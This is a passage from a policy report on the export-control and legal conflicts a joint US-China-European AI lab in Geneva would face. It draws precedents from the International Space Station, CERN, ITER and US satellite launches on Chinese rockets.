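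China's first uses of these powers were selective. On 2 May 2026 MOFCOM ordered Chinese parties not to recognise or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. This was its first such order under its older Blocking Rules of 2021. On 15 May the Ministry of Justice made its first finding under Decree 835, over a European Commission subsidy investigation, according to Linklaters' *China new rules on supply chain security*. Neither case concerned chips. A country's refusal to sell its own goods is also harder to call extraterritorial, but a condition on who may log in to a machine in Switzerland is much closer to what China objects to.

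### What European and Japanese authorities can control

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 requires a licence to export listed goods, software or technology from the Union, including by email. Sending French equipment to Geneva is fairly easy, because a general authorisation covers most listed items bound for Switzerland. Sending it on to Shanghai would fall under Switzerland's own controls, which draw largely on the same international lists.

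*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), by Allen and Goldston of the American think tank CSIS, compares what allied governments can restrict. Most allies can control advanced chips that are on no international list. But they often lack an equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, and they built their systems mainly to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

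For the lab, these differences affect three kinds of control:

- **End users.** France cannot simply add a Chinese institute to a general export blacklist. The EU can sanction a named organisation, but all the member states have to agree.
- **End uses.** EU governments can require a licence for an unlisted item meant for weapons of mass destruction, for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or for repressive surveillance. Training a powerful civilian model is not in itself one of these uses.
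- **Services.** The EU regulation covers technical assistance with listed items for those weapons and military uses, even when the person receiving it is a foreigner on a temporary visit to the EU. It contains no general ban on explaining controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in Lyon.

Japan comes closer to the American approach. It normally treats foreigners as residents if they work for a Japanese employer or have lived in Japan for six months, and sharing technology with a resident is not an export. Since May 2022 it has made an exception for residents, including Japanese citizens, who are under strong foreign influence, such as those who draw a large part of their income from a foreign government. Sharing technology with a scientist in Tokyo who is paid by the Chinese government could therefore require clearance, even if sharing it with a Chinese colleague without such ties would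 not.

All these rules only add to the American ones. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies and citizens to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The annex includes neither the EAR nor the ITAR, so a French company can carry out a BIS condition about Chinese users without breaking the statute.

### Excluding staff by nationality

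European discrimination law is a more likely source of conflict, especially if the lab does ITAR work. EU law protects EU citizens who work in another member state from nationality discrimination, but the EU's equality directives do not cover differences in treatment based on the nationality of people from outside the EU. A Chinese engineer at a French site would therefore rely on the French Labour Code, which bars employment decisions based on belonging to a nation or ethnic group. The employer could argue that the job genuinely required excluding the engineer and that the exclusion was proportionate, but an American regulation does not settle that question for a French court.

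American employers can also get into legal trouble by applying the rules too broadly. Honda Aircraft advertised jobs only to US citizens or, in some cases, to citizens and permanent residents, because it believed that the ITAR and the EAR required this. The Justice Department challenged the advertisements as discriminatory, since refugees and people granted asylum also count as US persons. In 2019 the company settled for $44,626 and agreed to change its practices.

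Canada's Supreme Court decided a related case in 2015. Bombardier, an aircraft manufacturer, had refused to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, because American authorities had denied him security clearance. A Quebec tribunal found discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled for Bombardier because nobody had proved that the American refusal was based on Latif's origin. The Court also warned that a company can be liable if it blindly carries out a discriminatory foreign decision. An ITAR condition that excludes people by nationality would supply the proof missing in Latif's case.

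The lab would be safer if it screened everyone for current employers, funding and obligations to foreign governments. The ITAR's test of "substantive contacts" partly allows this, but the lab cannot use it to admit Chinese staff to work that the State Department has not approved for China. Australian tribunals have granted defence contractors temporary exemptions from discrimination law so that the contractors could follow the ITAR. The lab's founding agreement could provide a similar exemption, with a right of appeal for the people it affects.

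### A licence condition the Chinese partner may not carry out

Suppose BIS approves the Chinese share of the lab's computing time on condition that no employee of a named institute in Xi'an uses the machines. The lab's Chinese partner, a public computing centre in Beijing, issues accounts to Chinese scientists, twelve of whom work for the institute.

The lab breaks its licence and may lose its supply of chips if the centre leaves the twelve accounts open, but closing them helps to carry out an American restriction on a Chinese organisation. The institute could sue under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law even before the Ministry of Justice makes a finding under Decree 835, though it would have to persuade the court that the condition was discriminatory. Once the ministry announces a finding against the condition, closing the accounts would clearly be unlawful.

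Locating the lab in a third country could add to the legal conflict. MOFCOM's 2021 Blocking Rules (*阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法*) apply when a foreign law improperly restricts dealings between Chinese parties and a third country. They could cover an American restriction that bars the institute from a laboratory in Geneva, but probably not one that bars it from a laboratory in Virginia, because no third country would be involved. Chinese parties who encounter a restriction covered by the rules have 30 days to report it to the ministry.

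The lab's Swiss administrators could protect the Beijing centre by closing the accounts themselves, but the Chinese prohibition applies to any organisation or individual. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026), a note by the law firm Jones Day, describes as unresolved whether the decree alone gives Chinese courts jurisdiction over a claim based on its extraterritorial reach. China could also retaliate without a court. If it put the lab on the Malicious Entity List, it could forbid Chinese organisations to cooperate with the lab, which would in effect end China's membership.

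A Chinese waiver is the most direct solution. Decree 835 lets Chinese citizens and organisations apply for permission to carry out a foreign measure within a stated scope. The Beijing centre could apply, but the Geneva lab and its French and Japanese staff could not. The decree sets no deadline for an answer and does not specify whether permission would defeat a lawsuit by the institute. To grant the waiver, the Chinese government would have to approve, in writing, an American ban on one of its own institutes.

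**A different American licence** might remove the need for a waiver. BIS could approve a list of named users instead of excluding an institute, and the lab could choose those users on its own scientific and security grounds. Then nobody in Beijing would have to close an account. But if the twelve scientists were the only qualified applicants left out, a Chinese court might treat the list as the same restriction in another form. BIS would also have to update the list whenever staff changed.

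The lab could divide its work between **separate legal entities**. A Swiss foundation could own the American chips and admit users, while the Beijing centre ran a second cluster not subject to the condition. The centre would no longer have to enforce American rules, but the institute's scientists would still be unable to use the main machine. A separate entity also does not guarantee protection, because Chinese countermeasures can extend to organisations that a listed party helped to set up or run, and the American remote-access rule covers indirect access.

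**Comity**, the respect that courts show to another country's laws, helps only after a dispute has begun. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C producers for fixing prices, and the producers replied that Chinese law required it. The US Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges must give a foreign government's account of its law respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive. In 2021 an appeals court accepted the defence and ordered the case dismissed. But BIS can suspend a licence without waiting for a court to weigh the two laws. Decree 835 allows governments to settle overlapping claims of jurisdiction through treaties or consultation. The lab's founding governments, unlike a private company, could do this before anyone opened an account.

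## What export controls did to the International Space Station

The International Space Station is the nearest precedent for a laboratory that the United States shares with a rival. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries run it, with the European countries taking part through the European Space Agency (ESA). Crews have lived on it since November 2000. American export law applied to the station throughout, so NASA, the American space agency, had to find a lawful way to share what the station needed.

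In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to study joint flights of the American space shuttle and the Soviet Salyut station. American worries about technology transfer helped to end this earlier plan. Aoki (2014), in *Analysis of the Legal Instruments Operating the ISS*, first describes those worries as the main cause, then argues that the true reason was the rapid worsening of relations between the two countries.

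By 1993 the United States saw cooperation with Russia as a way to limit the spread of missiles. It invited Russia to join the station, partly to get it to tighten its own export controls. Russia agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting states to restrict missile sales. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the United States also agreed to pay Russia $400 million for space station cooperation.

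### What Article 19 requires

Article 19 of the partners' founding treaty, the 1998 Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA), sets the rules for sharing technology (JAXA, *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*). Each partner must transfer, through its space agency, all the technical data and goods that both sides of a transfer consider necessary for that agency to carry out its own responsibilities on the station. But the same paragraph says that no state has to transfer anything "in contravention of its national laws or regulations".

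The United States would therefore not breach the treaty if the State Department refused a licence for an American circuit board that a Russian engineer needed. Aoki notes that a 1994 interim agreement between NASA and the Russian Space Agency had already made transfers subject to national law. Article 19 still has some effect, because the partners must deal with one another's requests quickly and officials deciding on a licence can see that the United States has promised to share what the station needs.

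How much a partner must share depends on the kind of data and who is sending it. National law can override every sharing rule in this table.

| What is transferred | Sender | Rule under Article 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Data for connecting modules, making them work together and keeping them safe | Space agency | Must transfer, normally without restrictions |
| Detailed design, manufacturing or processing data needed for the same purposes | Space agency | Must transfer, but may mark the data as restricted |
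| Classified data or goods | Space agency | No transfer unless both sides agree |
| Any data or goods | Company | Governments do their best to handle requests for permission quickly |

An agency can mark data as export-controlled, as a trade secret or as classified. An export-control notice may allow the receiving agency to use a drawing only for its own station duties, and require the sending state's written permission before anyone other than that agency and its contractors can have it. The receiving state must then make its agencies and companies follow the notice, if necessary by writing the conditions into their contracts. These obligations continue even if the state leaves the partnership.

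Article 19 does much less for companies than for the agencies. It encourages transfers between companies but otherwise leaves those transfers to national law. This difference mattered little while the agencies exchanged most of the data themselves, but it caused a long dispute once contractors had to work directly with foreign partners.

### What the auditors found in 1999

NASA had no formal export-control policy when the station programme began in 1984 or when the first partnership formed in 1988. The need for one became more pressing when Russia joined. By 1999 the House Committee on Science was concerned about safeguards, and Congress's auditors at GAO reported on them in *Export Controls* (1999).

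The Commerce Department issued NASA nine individual licences for station exports between April 1995 and May 1999. Six were for Russia, two for Italy and one for Germany. The Russian licences covered electronics such as memory chips and the units that route data and commands around the station. The Italian licences covered hatches and the mechanisms that join modules together. NASA amended its first Russian licence six times as the programme moved from prototypes to flight hardware and spares.

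Nine licences is a small number for a project of sixteen countries (Brazil was also involved at the time). The figure excludes any licences NASA's contractors obtained themselves, and NASA sent many things abroad under licence exceptions or without needing a licence. In 1998 these included a laptop, a bar-code reader and handrails for spacewalk training. GAO could not find out exactly how much NASA had exported this way, because each NASA centre kept its own records and the station office had no complete list.

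In May 1996 Commerce also gave NASA a special comprehensive licence. It let NASA and its approved contractors export anything on an agreed list without applying each time, and was supposed to make most individual licences unnecessary. NASA used it once, to send an electrical power system to Japan as a check of its own procedures. Japan returned the system within 30 days.

NASA's export officials said the list was more than three years old and needed reassessing, and that an individual licence was less trouble than an amendment. Commerce replied that adding an item required a single form. Both accounts could be true. The form may have been quick to complete, but NASA would still have had to review the technologies on the list.

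The State Department issued NASA no licences for the station, although NASA should have had at least one. In January 1997 NASA sent radiation-hardened electronic parts to Russia without realising that they were on the US Munitions List. The manufacturer had told a supplier that the parts fell under the lowest level of control. The supplier passed this on to NASA's contractor, which relied on it, and NASA relied on the contractor even though its own policy was to check. One of the nine Commerce licences covered other radiation-hardened parts for Russia, so the description "radiation-hardened" was not enough to show which department was responsible for a part.

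No one noticed the mistake until about 18 months later, in June 1998, when an American company applied to the State Department to send the same parts to Russia and the department asked NASA for its opinion. NASA then reminded the Russians that the parts were only for the station. The Russian company accounted for every part, and NASA accepted its answer in good faith.

GAO thought NASA should not rely on good faith alone as a general practice. After a Commerce Department review in 1998, NASA had developed procedures to verify that certain exports had reached their destinations, but it still did not check what the recipients were using them for. Commerce pointed out that the partners had signed agreements to follow the rules, and GAO answered that NASA needed some way of knowing whether they were following them.

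NASA avoided export-control problems with encryption by not sharing its encryption technology with Russia. The station needed encrypted links so that outsiders could not send it commands. NASA planned to share an American encryption standard with its European and Japanese partners if they agreed to protect it as the United States did. Russia and the United States would send data through some of the same infrastructure but use separate encryption, which NASA officials said both countries preferred. In 1999 NASA had not yet exported any encryption technology for the station.

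### The dispute over Europe's cargo vehicle

NASA's most serious export-control dispute over the station was with its European allies. It concerned the Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed 20-tonne spacecraft that ESA had developed to bring cargo to the station and dock automatically with the Russian segment.

Hardware for the station fell under the EAR, but the State Department had placed the new transfer vehicles on the US Munitions List. Export Law Blog (2007) explains that American contractors therefore needed a technical assistance agreement (TAA) whenever they passed technical data on the vehicles to their European counterparts.

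André Farand, an export-control specialist at the European Space Agency (ESA), told SpaceNews in 2007 that the agency had gone 15 years without trouble. ESA read the station's Intergovernmental Agreement as already covering data and goods that passed between civil servants at the partner agencies. Then in 2004 American companies asked ESA to sign technical assistance agreements for Columbus, its laboratory module, and more requests followed.

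ESA would not accept some of the TAAs' terms. Its officials have immunity from certain national laws, much as United Nations officials do, and some TAAs contained terms meant to override that immunity. ESA feared that accepting them would set a precedent. Other TAAs covered only its sites in Germany, Italy or the Netherlands, so the station directorate in the Netherlands could not have discussed the data with ESA's headquarters in Paris or with a Spanish colleague. Some of ESA's own contractors had signed TAAs that stopped them from talking to ESA.

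The governments had provided for ESA's many member states, but only for transfers by their own agencies. Under Article 19, anything an agency sends to ESA counts as going to all the European partner states and to ESA's designated station contractors unless the sender says otherwise. This rule did not cover companies' technical assistance agreements. Each company wrote its own, often guarding against the worst case, and even a change of address could take months to get through the State and Defense Departments.

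NASA could not leave its contractors out, because they made up most of its operations workforce. In December 2006 its administrator, Mike Griffin, asked Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice for help. By 5 April he had received no reply.

In February 2007 IISTF, an independent task force set up by Congress to examine the station's safety, sided with NASA. It called the ITAR restrictions, together with the partners' refusal to sign TAAs, a threat to safe operations. The cargo vehicle was due to dock with an occupied station on its first flight, and controllers in Toulouse, Moscow and Houston would have to coordinate during the approach. The task force recommended an exemption that would let NASA's contractors deal directly with foreign partners, including when something went wrong in flight. It wanted the exemption in place by the summer of 2007, SpaceNews reported at the time.

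NASA turned instead to civil servants, whom an existing ITAR exemption allowed to give foreigners certain technical data. Berger (2007), in *Export Rules Boost U.S. Civil Servant Role in ATV Mission*, reports that by May NASA was training these civil servants for problem-solving work that would normally have gone mainly to contractors. William Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, said talks with the State Department had made some progress, but he did not expect big changes. He had said earlier that NASA could manage without the contractors, but with less support than it wanted.

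ESA had strong reasons to complain about the TAAs, but Farand knew of no case in which its reluctance to sign them had substantially delayed a major delivery. ESA had signed when an agreement was clearly needed to prevent a delay. When SpaceNews asked a NASA export specialist for a specific example of harm from the export controls, the specialist answered in almost the same general terms as Griffin's letter.

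ESA launched the vehicle in March 2008, and it carried out docking demonstrations at the station the following month. The task force warned about what might happen in an emergency, so the lack of an example does not prove the warning wrong. The evidence that the rules slowed the work and raised its cost is much stronger than the evidence that they endangered the crew.

Some American engineers thought the controls were pointless. A Boeing manager told FlightGlobal that the station's technology was 20 years old and that the ITAR were irrelevant to it. His argument applies better to the station's older modules than to the cargo vehicle, which used new technology to approach and dock without a pilot.

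### Paying Russia while the law forbade it

NASA nearly lost its seats on Russian spacecraft because of a separate American law. The law restricted payments to Russia rather than shipments, so it was not an export control, but it had the same aim of stopping dangerous technology from spreading.

NASA paid Russia about $800 million for station work between 1994 and 1998. Reports that Russian organisations were helping Iran to develop missiles then led Congress to pass the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000. Section 6 prohibited the US government from paying the Russian government or its space agency in connection with the station. The president could lift the ban by determining that Russia opposed such help to Iran and was working to prevent it, and that its space agency had given none for at least a year. Neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush made that determination.

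The ban became a problem when NASA began to run out of other ways to get astronauts home. In 2001 Bush cancelled a planned American lifeboat for the station, and in 2004 he announced that the shuttle would retire in 2010. After that, only Russia's Soyuz capsule could carry crews until NASA had a new vehicle. The ban allowed payments to prevent imminent loss of life on the station, but not payments for routine flights.

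Congress responded with a series of temporary waivers.

| Waiver passed | NASA could pay Russia until |
|---|---|
| November 2005 | The end of 2011 |
| September 2008 | 1 July 2016 |
| 2013 | The end of 2020 |
| December 2019 | The end of 2025 |

Soon after the first waiver, NASA agreed to pay $43.6 million for one round trip, according to *NASA Had No Choice But To Buy Soyuz Flights* (2006). The second waiver was harder to obtain. A Soyuz took 36 months to build, so in 2008 NASA had to order the capsules it would need in 2012. After Russia sent troops into Georgia in August 2008, the senator who was the main supporter of a separate waiver bill said it had almost no chance of passing, *Bush Signs NASA Budget, Soyuz Waiver Into Law* reports. The following month, Congress instead included the waiver in a large spending law.

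Congress put the 2019 waiver in a spending law too. *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing* (2019) explains that NASA had expected to be using American capsules by then, but they were late. SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts in 2020, and NASA no longer depended on buying seats from Russia.

In a later law on sanctions against Russia, Congress excluded NASA's activities from the sanctions altogether (Counsel Stack, *Exception relating to activities of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*). Unlike the Soyuz waivers, this exception has no end date.

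The partnership also survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 the United States and Russia agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, and in July 2026 Russia agreed to continue these exchanges and keep operating the station through 2030. According to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026), the practical reason is that the American and Russian segments depend on each other, and at least one person from each country must be aboard at all times to operate them.

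### Why China stayed outside

China has never been a partner in the station and has built its own. Since 2011 a US law, the Wolf Amendment, has also restricted NASA's dealings with China. NASA may not use its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies, or to host official Chinese visitors at its sites, unless Congress specifically authorises the activity or NASA certifies it to Congress in advance. To do so, NASA must consult the FBI and certify that the activity poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not involve officials whom the United States has linked to human-rights abuses.

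That procedure makes limited cooperation possible. In 2023 NASA used it to let researchers it funds apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back. Getting a certificate for one set of rocks is much easier than getting one for a laboratory whose research nobody can list in advance.

The amendment is a condition in the annual law that funds NASA, so its wording can change every year. The act for fiscal 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), covered spending up to 30 September 2026. President Trump signed it in January, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). A lab that planned to work with NASA would have to check the amendment's wording in each new funding law.

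The amendment would probably have little direct effect on the Geneva lab. It binds NASA and the White House's science and space policy offices, but not the Commerce or Energy Departments, and it covers only bilateral cooperation. A treaty among four governments is not bilateral, although a side agreement between the White House science office and a Chinese ministry would be. In 2013 a NASA centre misread "bilateral" and turned Chinese astronomers away from a scientific conference. Wolf himself objected that his law did not require this, and NASA reversed the decision.

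In September 2025 NASA went further by its own choice and imposed new employment restrictions on Chinese nationals, as Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2025) noted. NASA confirmed that it had limited their access to its buildings, materials and computer networks. Unlike deemed-export rules, these restrictions applied to Chinese nationals regardless of which technology they would see. If the joint lab put some of its machines at an American government site, the agency in charge could exclude Chinese staff in the same way, even if BIS had licensed everything they needed.

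### The relief of 2024

In October 2024, nearly eighteen years after Griffin's letter, the Commerce and State Departments loosened many space export controls. *US Relaxing Space Export Controls* (Zhang, 2024) describes several changes that would have helped NASA in its dispute with ESA.

Commerce moved some less sensitive spacecraft parts to a lower level of control, so that exporters can send them without a licence to most EU and NATO countries and to other allies such as Japan. It reclassified a few simpler items, including certain sensors and cable assemblies, which no longer need a licence for any country except China, Russia and Venezuela. It also confirmed that its licence exception for government agencies covers exports under NASA's Space Act Agreements, of which more than 600 are with foreign organisations. Another change put future commercial stations in a category that had previously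 covered only items for the International Space Station. (The EAR also have a licence exception for some urgent deliveries of station equipment.)

The State Department proposed to remove spacecraft with commercial docking systems from the ITAR if they can dock only with a cooperating spacecraft. Those that can dock with an uncooperative spacecraft would stay controlled. It also proposed a licence exemption for four NASA programmes: the Orion crew capsule, the Lunar Gateway station, the Roman Space Telescope and Mars Sample Return. The exemption would not cover launch vehicles, because the same technology can deliver weapons.

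Commerce issued its reclassifications as an interim final rule, which took effect while the department was still inviting comments. State's docking change and its exemption for the four programmes were still proposals in December 2024. Exporters could not rely on them until the department adopted them, so NASA would still need the ordinary approvals in the meantime.

An exemption for named programmes is close to what a joint AI lab would want. But the NASA programmes involved friendly countries, and the new rules did little for China. For instance, the proposed relief for crewed spacecraft used in tourism or research excludes every country in Group D:5, which includes China.

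### What carries over to an AI lab

The way the station was built let its partners keep most of their technology to themselves. Each partner registered its own modules and kept legal jurisdiction over them. Engineers measured the parts that would meet in orbit, checked the cables and fluid connections between them, and tested new hardware on the ground with a simulation of what was already in space. An Italian team doing this work had to know the size of an American hatch and the signals that would pass through a cable, but not how to manufacture the computer at the other end. Under Article 19, likewise, data about connections normally moves freely, while design data can carry restrictions.

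A trained AI model has no such connection points between its makers' contributions. If American, Chinese and French researchers at the Geneva lab each brought data and training methods to one large run, the result would be a single set of weights combining their contributions, and no one could remove the American part before giving the model to China. The researchers would also work on the same code every day, which in the station's terms would mean constantly sharing design data rather than just the measurements of a hatch.

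Model weights are also easier to copy than a space station module. Russia could dock with an American module for twenty years without gaining the means to build one, but a member that received the lab's weights could keep using them after it left. Article 19 would still require that member to respect the markings on the data, but the other members would have little way to check whether it did. NASA had trouble confirming how Russia used a box of electronic parts, even though it could at least ask the Russian company to count them.

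The AI lab would start from a better position in one respect, because its model weights have not been on the control list since November 2026, whereas NASA needed Commerce licences to send memory chips to Russia. Most of the lab's licensing would concern accelerators and Chinese computing time. But the comprehensive licence of 1996 shows the risk of relying on a fixed list of approved hardware. Its list was out of date within about three years, even though the station's hardware changed slowly. AI chips change faster, and total processing performance (TPP) more than doubled between Nvidia's H100 and B200.

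The division between agencies and companies would be a bigger problem for the lab than it was for NASA. Much of the knowledge of how to train advanced models belongs to private companies, and an agreement copied from Article 19 would promise their engineers only quick handling of licence applications. NASA could train civil servants to take over some of its contractors' work because it already had flight controllers on its staff. The American government has far fewer people who have trained a frontier model, so the lab would have to hire them itself or negotiate better terms for companies.

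Copying the treaty's rule on ESA could even make things worse. The rule treated a transfer to ESA as a transfer to every European member, which was convenient because all of them were friendly to Washington. Under the same rule, anything an American agency sent to the Geneva lab would count as going to China as well as to France and Japan. A document that the lab could otherwise lawfully receive and show to its permanent staff might then need a licence for China.

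Congress kept making exceptions for Russia, even after the war in Georgia, because Americans would otherwise have had no way to reach a laboratory that their country had largely paid for. China would have much less leverage in a lab that ran on American chips, because the machines would keep working for everyone else if the United States refused to renew China's access.

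## Arranging the lab so that it needs fewer permissions

Before asking Washington for licences or new rules, the founders of the Geneva lab could choose a way of working that triggers fewer controls. They could publish everything, assemble finished parts from each member, keep the machines under guard, or give China the results but no role in developing them. Each option is lawful only if the founders disclose it fully to BIS and the other licensing authorities, and using one to hide a Chinese user would be evasion.

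### Publishing everything

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, is also in Geneva, so it deals with the same Swiss licensing office as the example lab would. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* bars it from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. Physicists from American and Chinese institutes work on its experiments.

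If the AI lab adopted the same rule, its published papers, code and weights would be outside the EAR, and even Chinese institutes on the Entity List could download them.

Equipment can still need a permit. In November 2024 the Swiss economic affairs secretariat (SECO) gave CERN a two-year permit to send two circuit boards to a university in Mexico (*Permis d'exportation pour des biens industriels No. 8049778*, 2024). The boards fell under a control-list entry for radiation-resistant electronics, which particle detectors need and military satellites can use. For goods that need no permit, a technical expert must certify on a CERN (2018) form that they have compared the shipment with the Swiss control lists. For some goods that do need one, CERN tells its staff to obtain an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what, before applying.

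An open AI lab would still need permission for its hardware in the same way, and for any computing time Chinese institutions used above the BIS limit. It could stay under the limit by restricting those institutions to 757 H100s at once. At half their peak speed, those chips would take about a month to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training. That much computing is enough for a lot of research on how models behave, but far too little to train a leading model.

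How much a lab would lose by publishing depends on what the lab is for. A lab that studies how to test and control AI systems would lose little, because it wants others to adopt its methods. Putting the weights of high-risk systems on the internet would defeat the purpose of the lab that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose. Founders who wanted both kinds of research could separate them, but only the open part would fall outside the controls.

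A laboratory that works openly can still lose partners or funding for political reasons. CERN let its cooperation agreements with Russia lapse in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which American and Soviet academies helped found near Vienna in 1972, studied shared problems such as energy and pollution, but the Reagan administration ended US government funding for it in 1982. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences then had to use private money to keep up American membership.

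### Assembling finished parts

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, belongs jointly to the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. According to Science|Business, a news outlet on research policy, the EU contributes about half the cost and the others 9.1% each, largely in the form of parts. Under the ITER Agreement, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), each member delivers components that meet agreed specifications through its own domestic agency.

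ITER's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (2012), for example, covers American instruments for measuring the hot gas inside the reactor. China has 18 such arrangements and had finished manufacturing and delivery under seven of them by early 2025, according to a presentation by the Worldwide Industrial Fusion Network (2025).

Like the space station treaty, the ITER Agreement does not require any member to transfer anything contrary to its export laws. ITER therefore built its own procedure around the members' licensing systems:

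1. **Finding the controlled items.** ITER's export-control officer, Akko Maas, compared the reactor's planned parts with the members' control lists, which differ from country to country. ITER's *Anything to declare?* explains that the aim was to prevent customs officers from stopping a part on its way to the site. By October 2010, ITER (2010) reported, the organisation and the domestic agencies had drafted lists of everything that might need a licence.
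2. **Bringing the officials together.** A working group of about twenty people from the members' governments, domestic agencies and licensing authorities discusses problems in advance. It does not interfere with any member's decision on a licence.
3. **Certifying the use.** ITER issues end-user certificates for many purchases. It had issued 20 by December 2013, as Maas (2013), in *Export Control*, told a conference.
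4. **Managing the rest internally.** A management board inside ITER, on which France sits as host, deals with export-control questions.

ITER's members also foresaw that the project might invent something sensitive. ITER's council can propose new technology for international control lists, but only if every member agrees. If a joint AI lab adopted the same rule, the United States and China could each veto the lab's proposals, but not each other's national lists.

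Supplying finished parts to ITER did not remove the need for American licences to share technical knowledge. In 2007 the Commerce Department classified as EAR99 both a system that recovers unspent fuel from the reactor's exhaust and the technology to develop and use it. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) warns that refinements to a published design can be controlled. It adds that American national laboratories had obtained licences to transfer technology to ITER, its partners and their technical representatives, some of whom had ties to institutions under extra US restrictions.

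*Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D* (Hollis and Maynard, 2015) identifies two of these licences at Los Alamos, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory. One covers the development of certain refrigeration and hydrogen-storage equipment for handling tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels fusion reactors and is also used in nuclear weapons. The other covers hazard analysis for the whole tritium plant. Engineers need to know how a plant's parts work to judge whether it is safe, although they can build a component from its specification alone.

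The licences are an encouraging precedent because they let American laboratories share weapons-related technology with a project that includes China and Russia. But they took a lot of preparation, even though the machine's design was largely public.

An AI lab could not divide one training run in this way, but it could connect finished systems. China could run a model in Shanghai and the United States another in Virginia, while France and Japan supplied tests and monitoring software. Geneva would send both models the same questions and have each check the other's answers, without anyone handing over weights or private code.

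Under current American law, this would avoid fewer permissions for sharing knowledge than it did at ITER, since most AI know-how is not on the control list. It would do more to reduce the permissions needed for computing time, because Chinese institutions would not need a share of the chips in Geneva if they worked on machines they already had at home. China's draft export rules would also help, because they do not cover access to a model through an interface.

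The research would suffer, though, because an interface does not give safety researchers the weights. Each member would also keep its own programme for building advanced models, so the lab would not end the race between them.

A project built from national contributions also depends on every member continuing to deliver. After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU auditors found that sanctions on transport had slowed deliveries of Russian parts to ITER, the fusion project in France. Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* reports that a project spokesman saw "remarkably little effect". Russia is still a member, and its science minister toured the site in July 2026 (ITER, *Member visit*, 2026). A joint AI lab that relied on models running in member countries would be more exposed than ITER, because a government could switch off a model in Shanghai or Virginia at any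 moment, whereas a magnet that has reached France stays there.

### Keeping the machines under guard

A technology safeguards agreement lets American equipment operate in another country while people authorised by the US government control access to it. The UK government's *Agreement in the form of an Exchange of Notes* (2020) sets such terms for American rockets and satellites at British spaceports. It had not entered into force when the UK government printed it in October 2020.

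The agreement creates two kinds of restricted space. Both governments designate "segregated areas", which only people authorised by the US government may enter freely. British authorities can enter them to carry out their duties, under agreed procedures. Britain designates "controlled areas", where people authorised by Britain or other participating governments may also work. Americans still control access to the American equipment there 24 hours a day, from its arrival to its return. US officials may inspect the equipment at any time and watch it by closed-circuit television.

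Conversation is restricted as strictly as access. Americans may not help British participants design, repair, operate or even use the equipment unless the US government authorises it. Before anything arrives, both governments must approve a security plan that includes measures for emergencies.

None of this replaces an export licence. The United States says it intends to approve the necessary licences but keeps full authority to refuse them. It can suspend or revoke a licence if it decides that someone may have broken the terms, and after a revocation Britain must help send the equipment back.

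In one clause, Britain promises not to let countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime contribute significant equipment, staff or money to essential parts of its launch sites, unless both governments agree otherwise. China is outside that regime, so if the Geneva lab's founders copied the clause, they would exclude one of their own members.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

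China had accepted American safeguards on its own territory three decades earlier. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 left the United States short of rockets, and in September 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-built commercial satellites. In return, China signed agreements on safeguards, liability and fair pricing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology updated in 2003, the two governments signed the safeguards agreement in December 1988 and a new one in February 1993.

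Monitors from the US Defense Department were to guard the satellites and attend technical meetings. Engineers could exchange "form, fit and function" data, meaning what they needed to mount a satellite on a rocket, but could not help improve the rocket. After the Tiananmen sanctions, each project also needed a presidential waiver. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 projects. By September 1998 China had launched 24 American-built satellites, and three of those launches had failed completely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Space Program* (1998).

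There were too few monitors from the start. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May 1999 that the first launch, in April 1990, passed without significant security breaches, but that officials and engineers later identified security equipment nobody had activated and transfers of know-how nobody had monitored. The Air Force asked for a dedicated organisation of 8 to 11 people and did not get it. The committee could not establish that anyone had set aside the $729,800 needed for five years of monitoring.

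In 1992 the Bush administration moved licensing of the less sensitive satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. State required monitors as a standard condition of its licences, but Commerce did not. As a result, three launch campaigns in 1995 and 1996 had no monitors.

The first of these ended on 26 January 1995, when a Chinese rocket exploded while carrying Apstar 2, a satellite made by the American company Hughes. The insurers wanted an explanation, so Hughes investigated, and a Commerce official allowed Hughes to release its analysis to China without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

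Commerce later told Congress that Hughes had worked without the Chinese and had released only information already authorised. The Defense Department, which had received incomplete documents, concluded instead that Hughes had worked closely with Chinese engineers and had taught them enough to correct their calculations of the forces on a rocket in flight, calculations that are also used for missiles.

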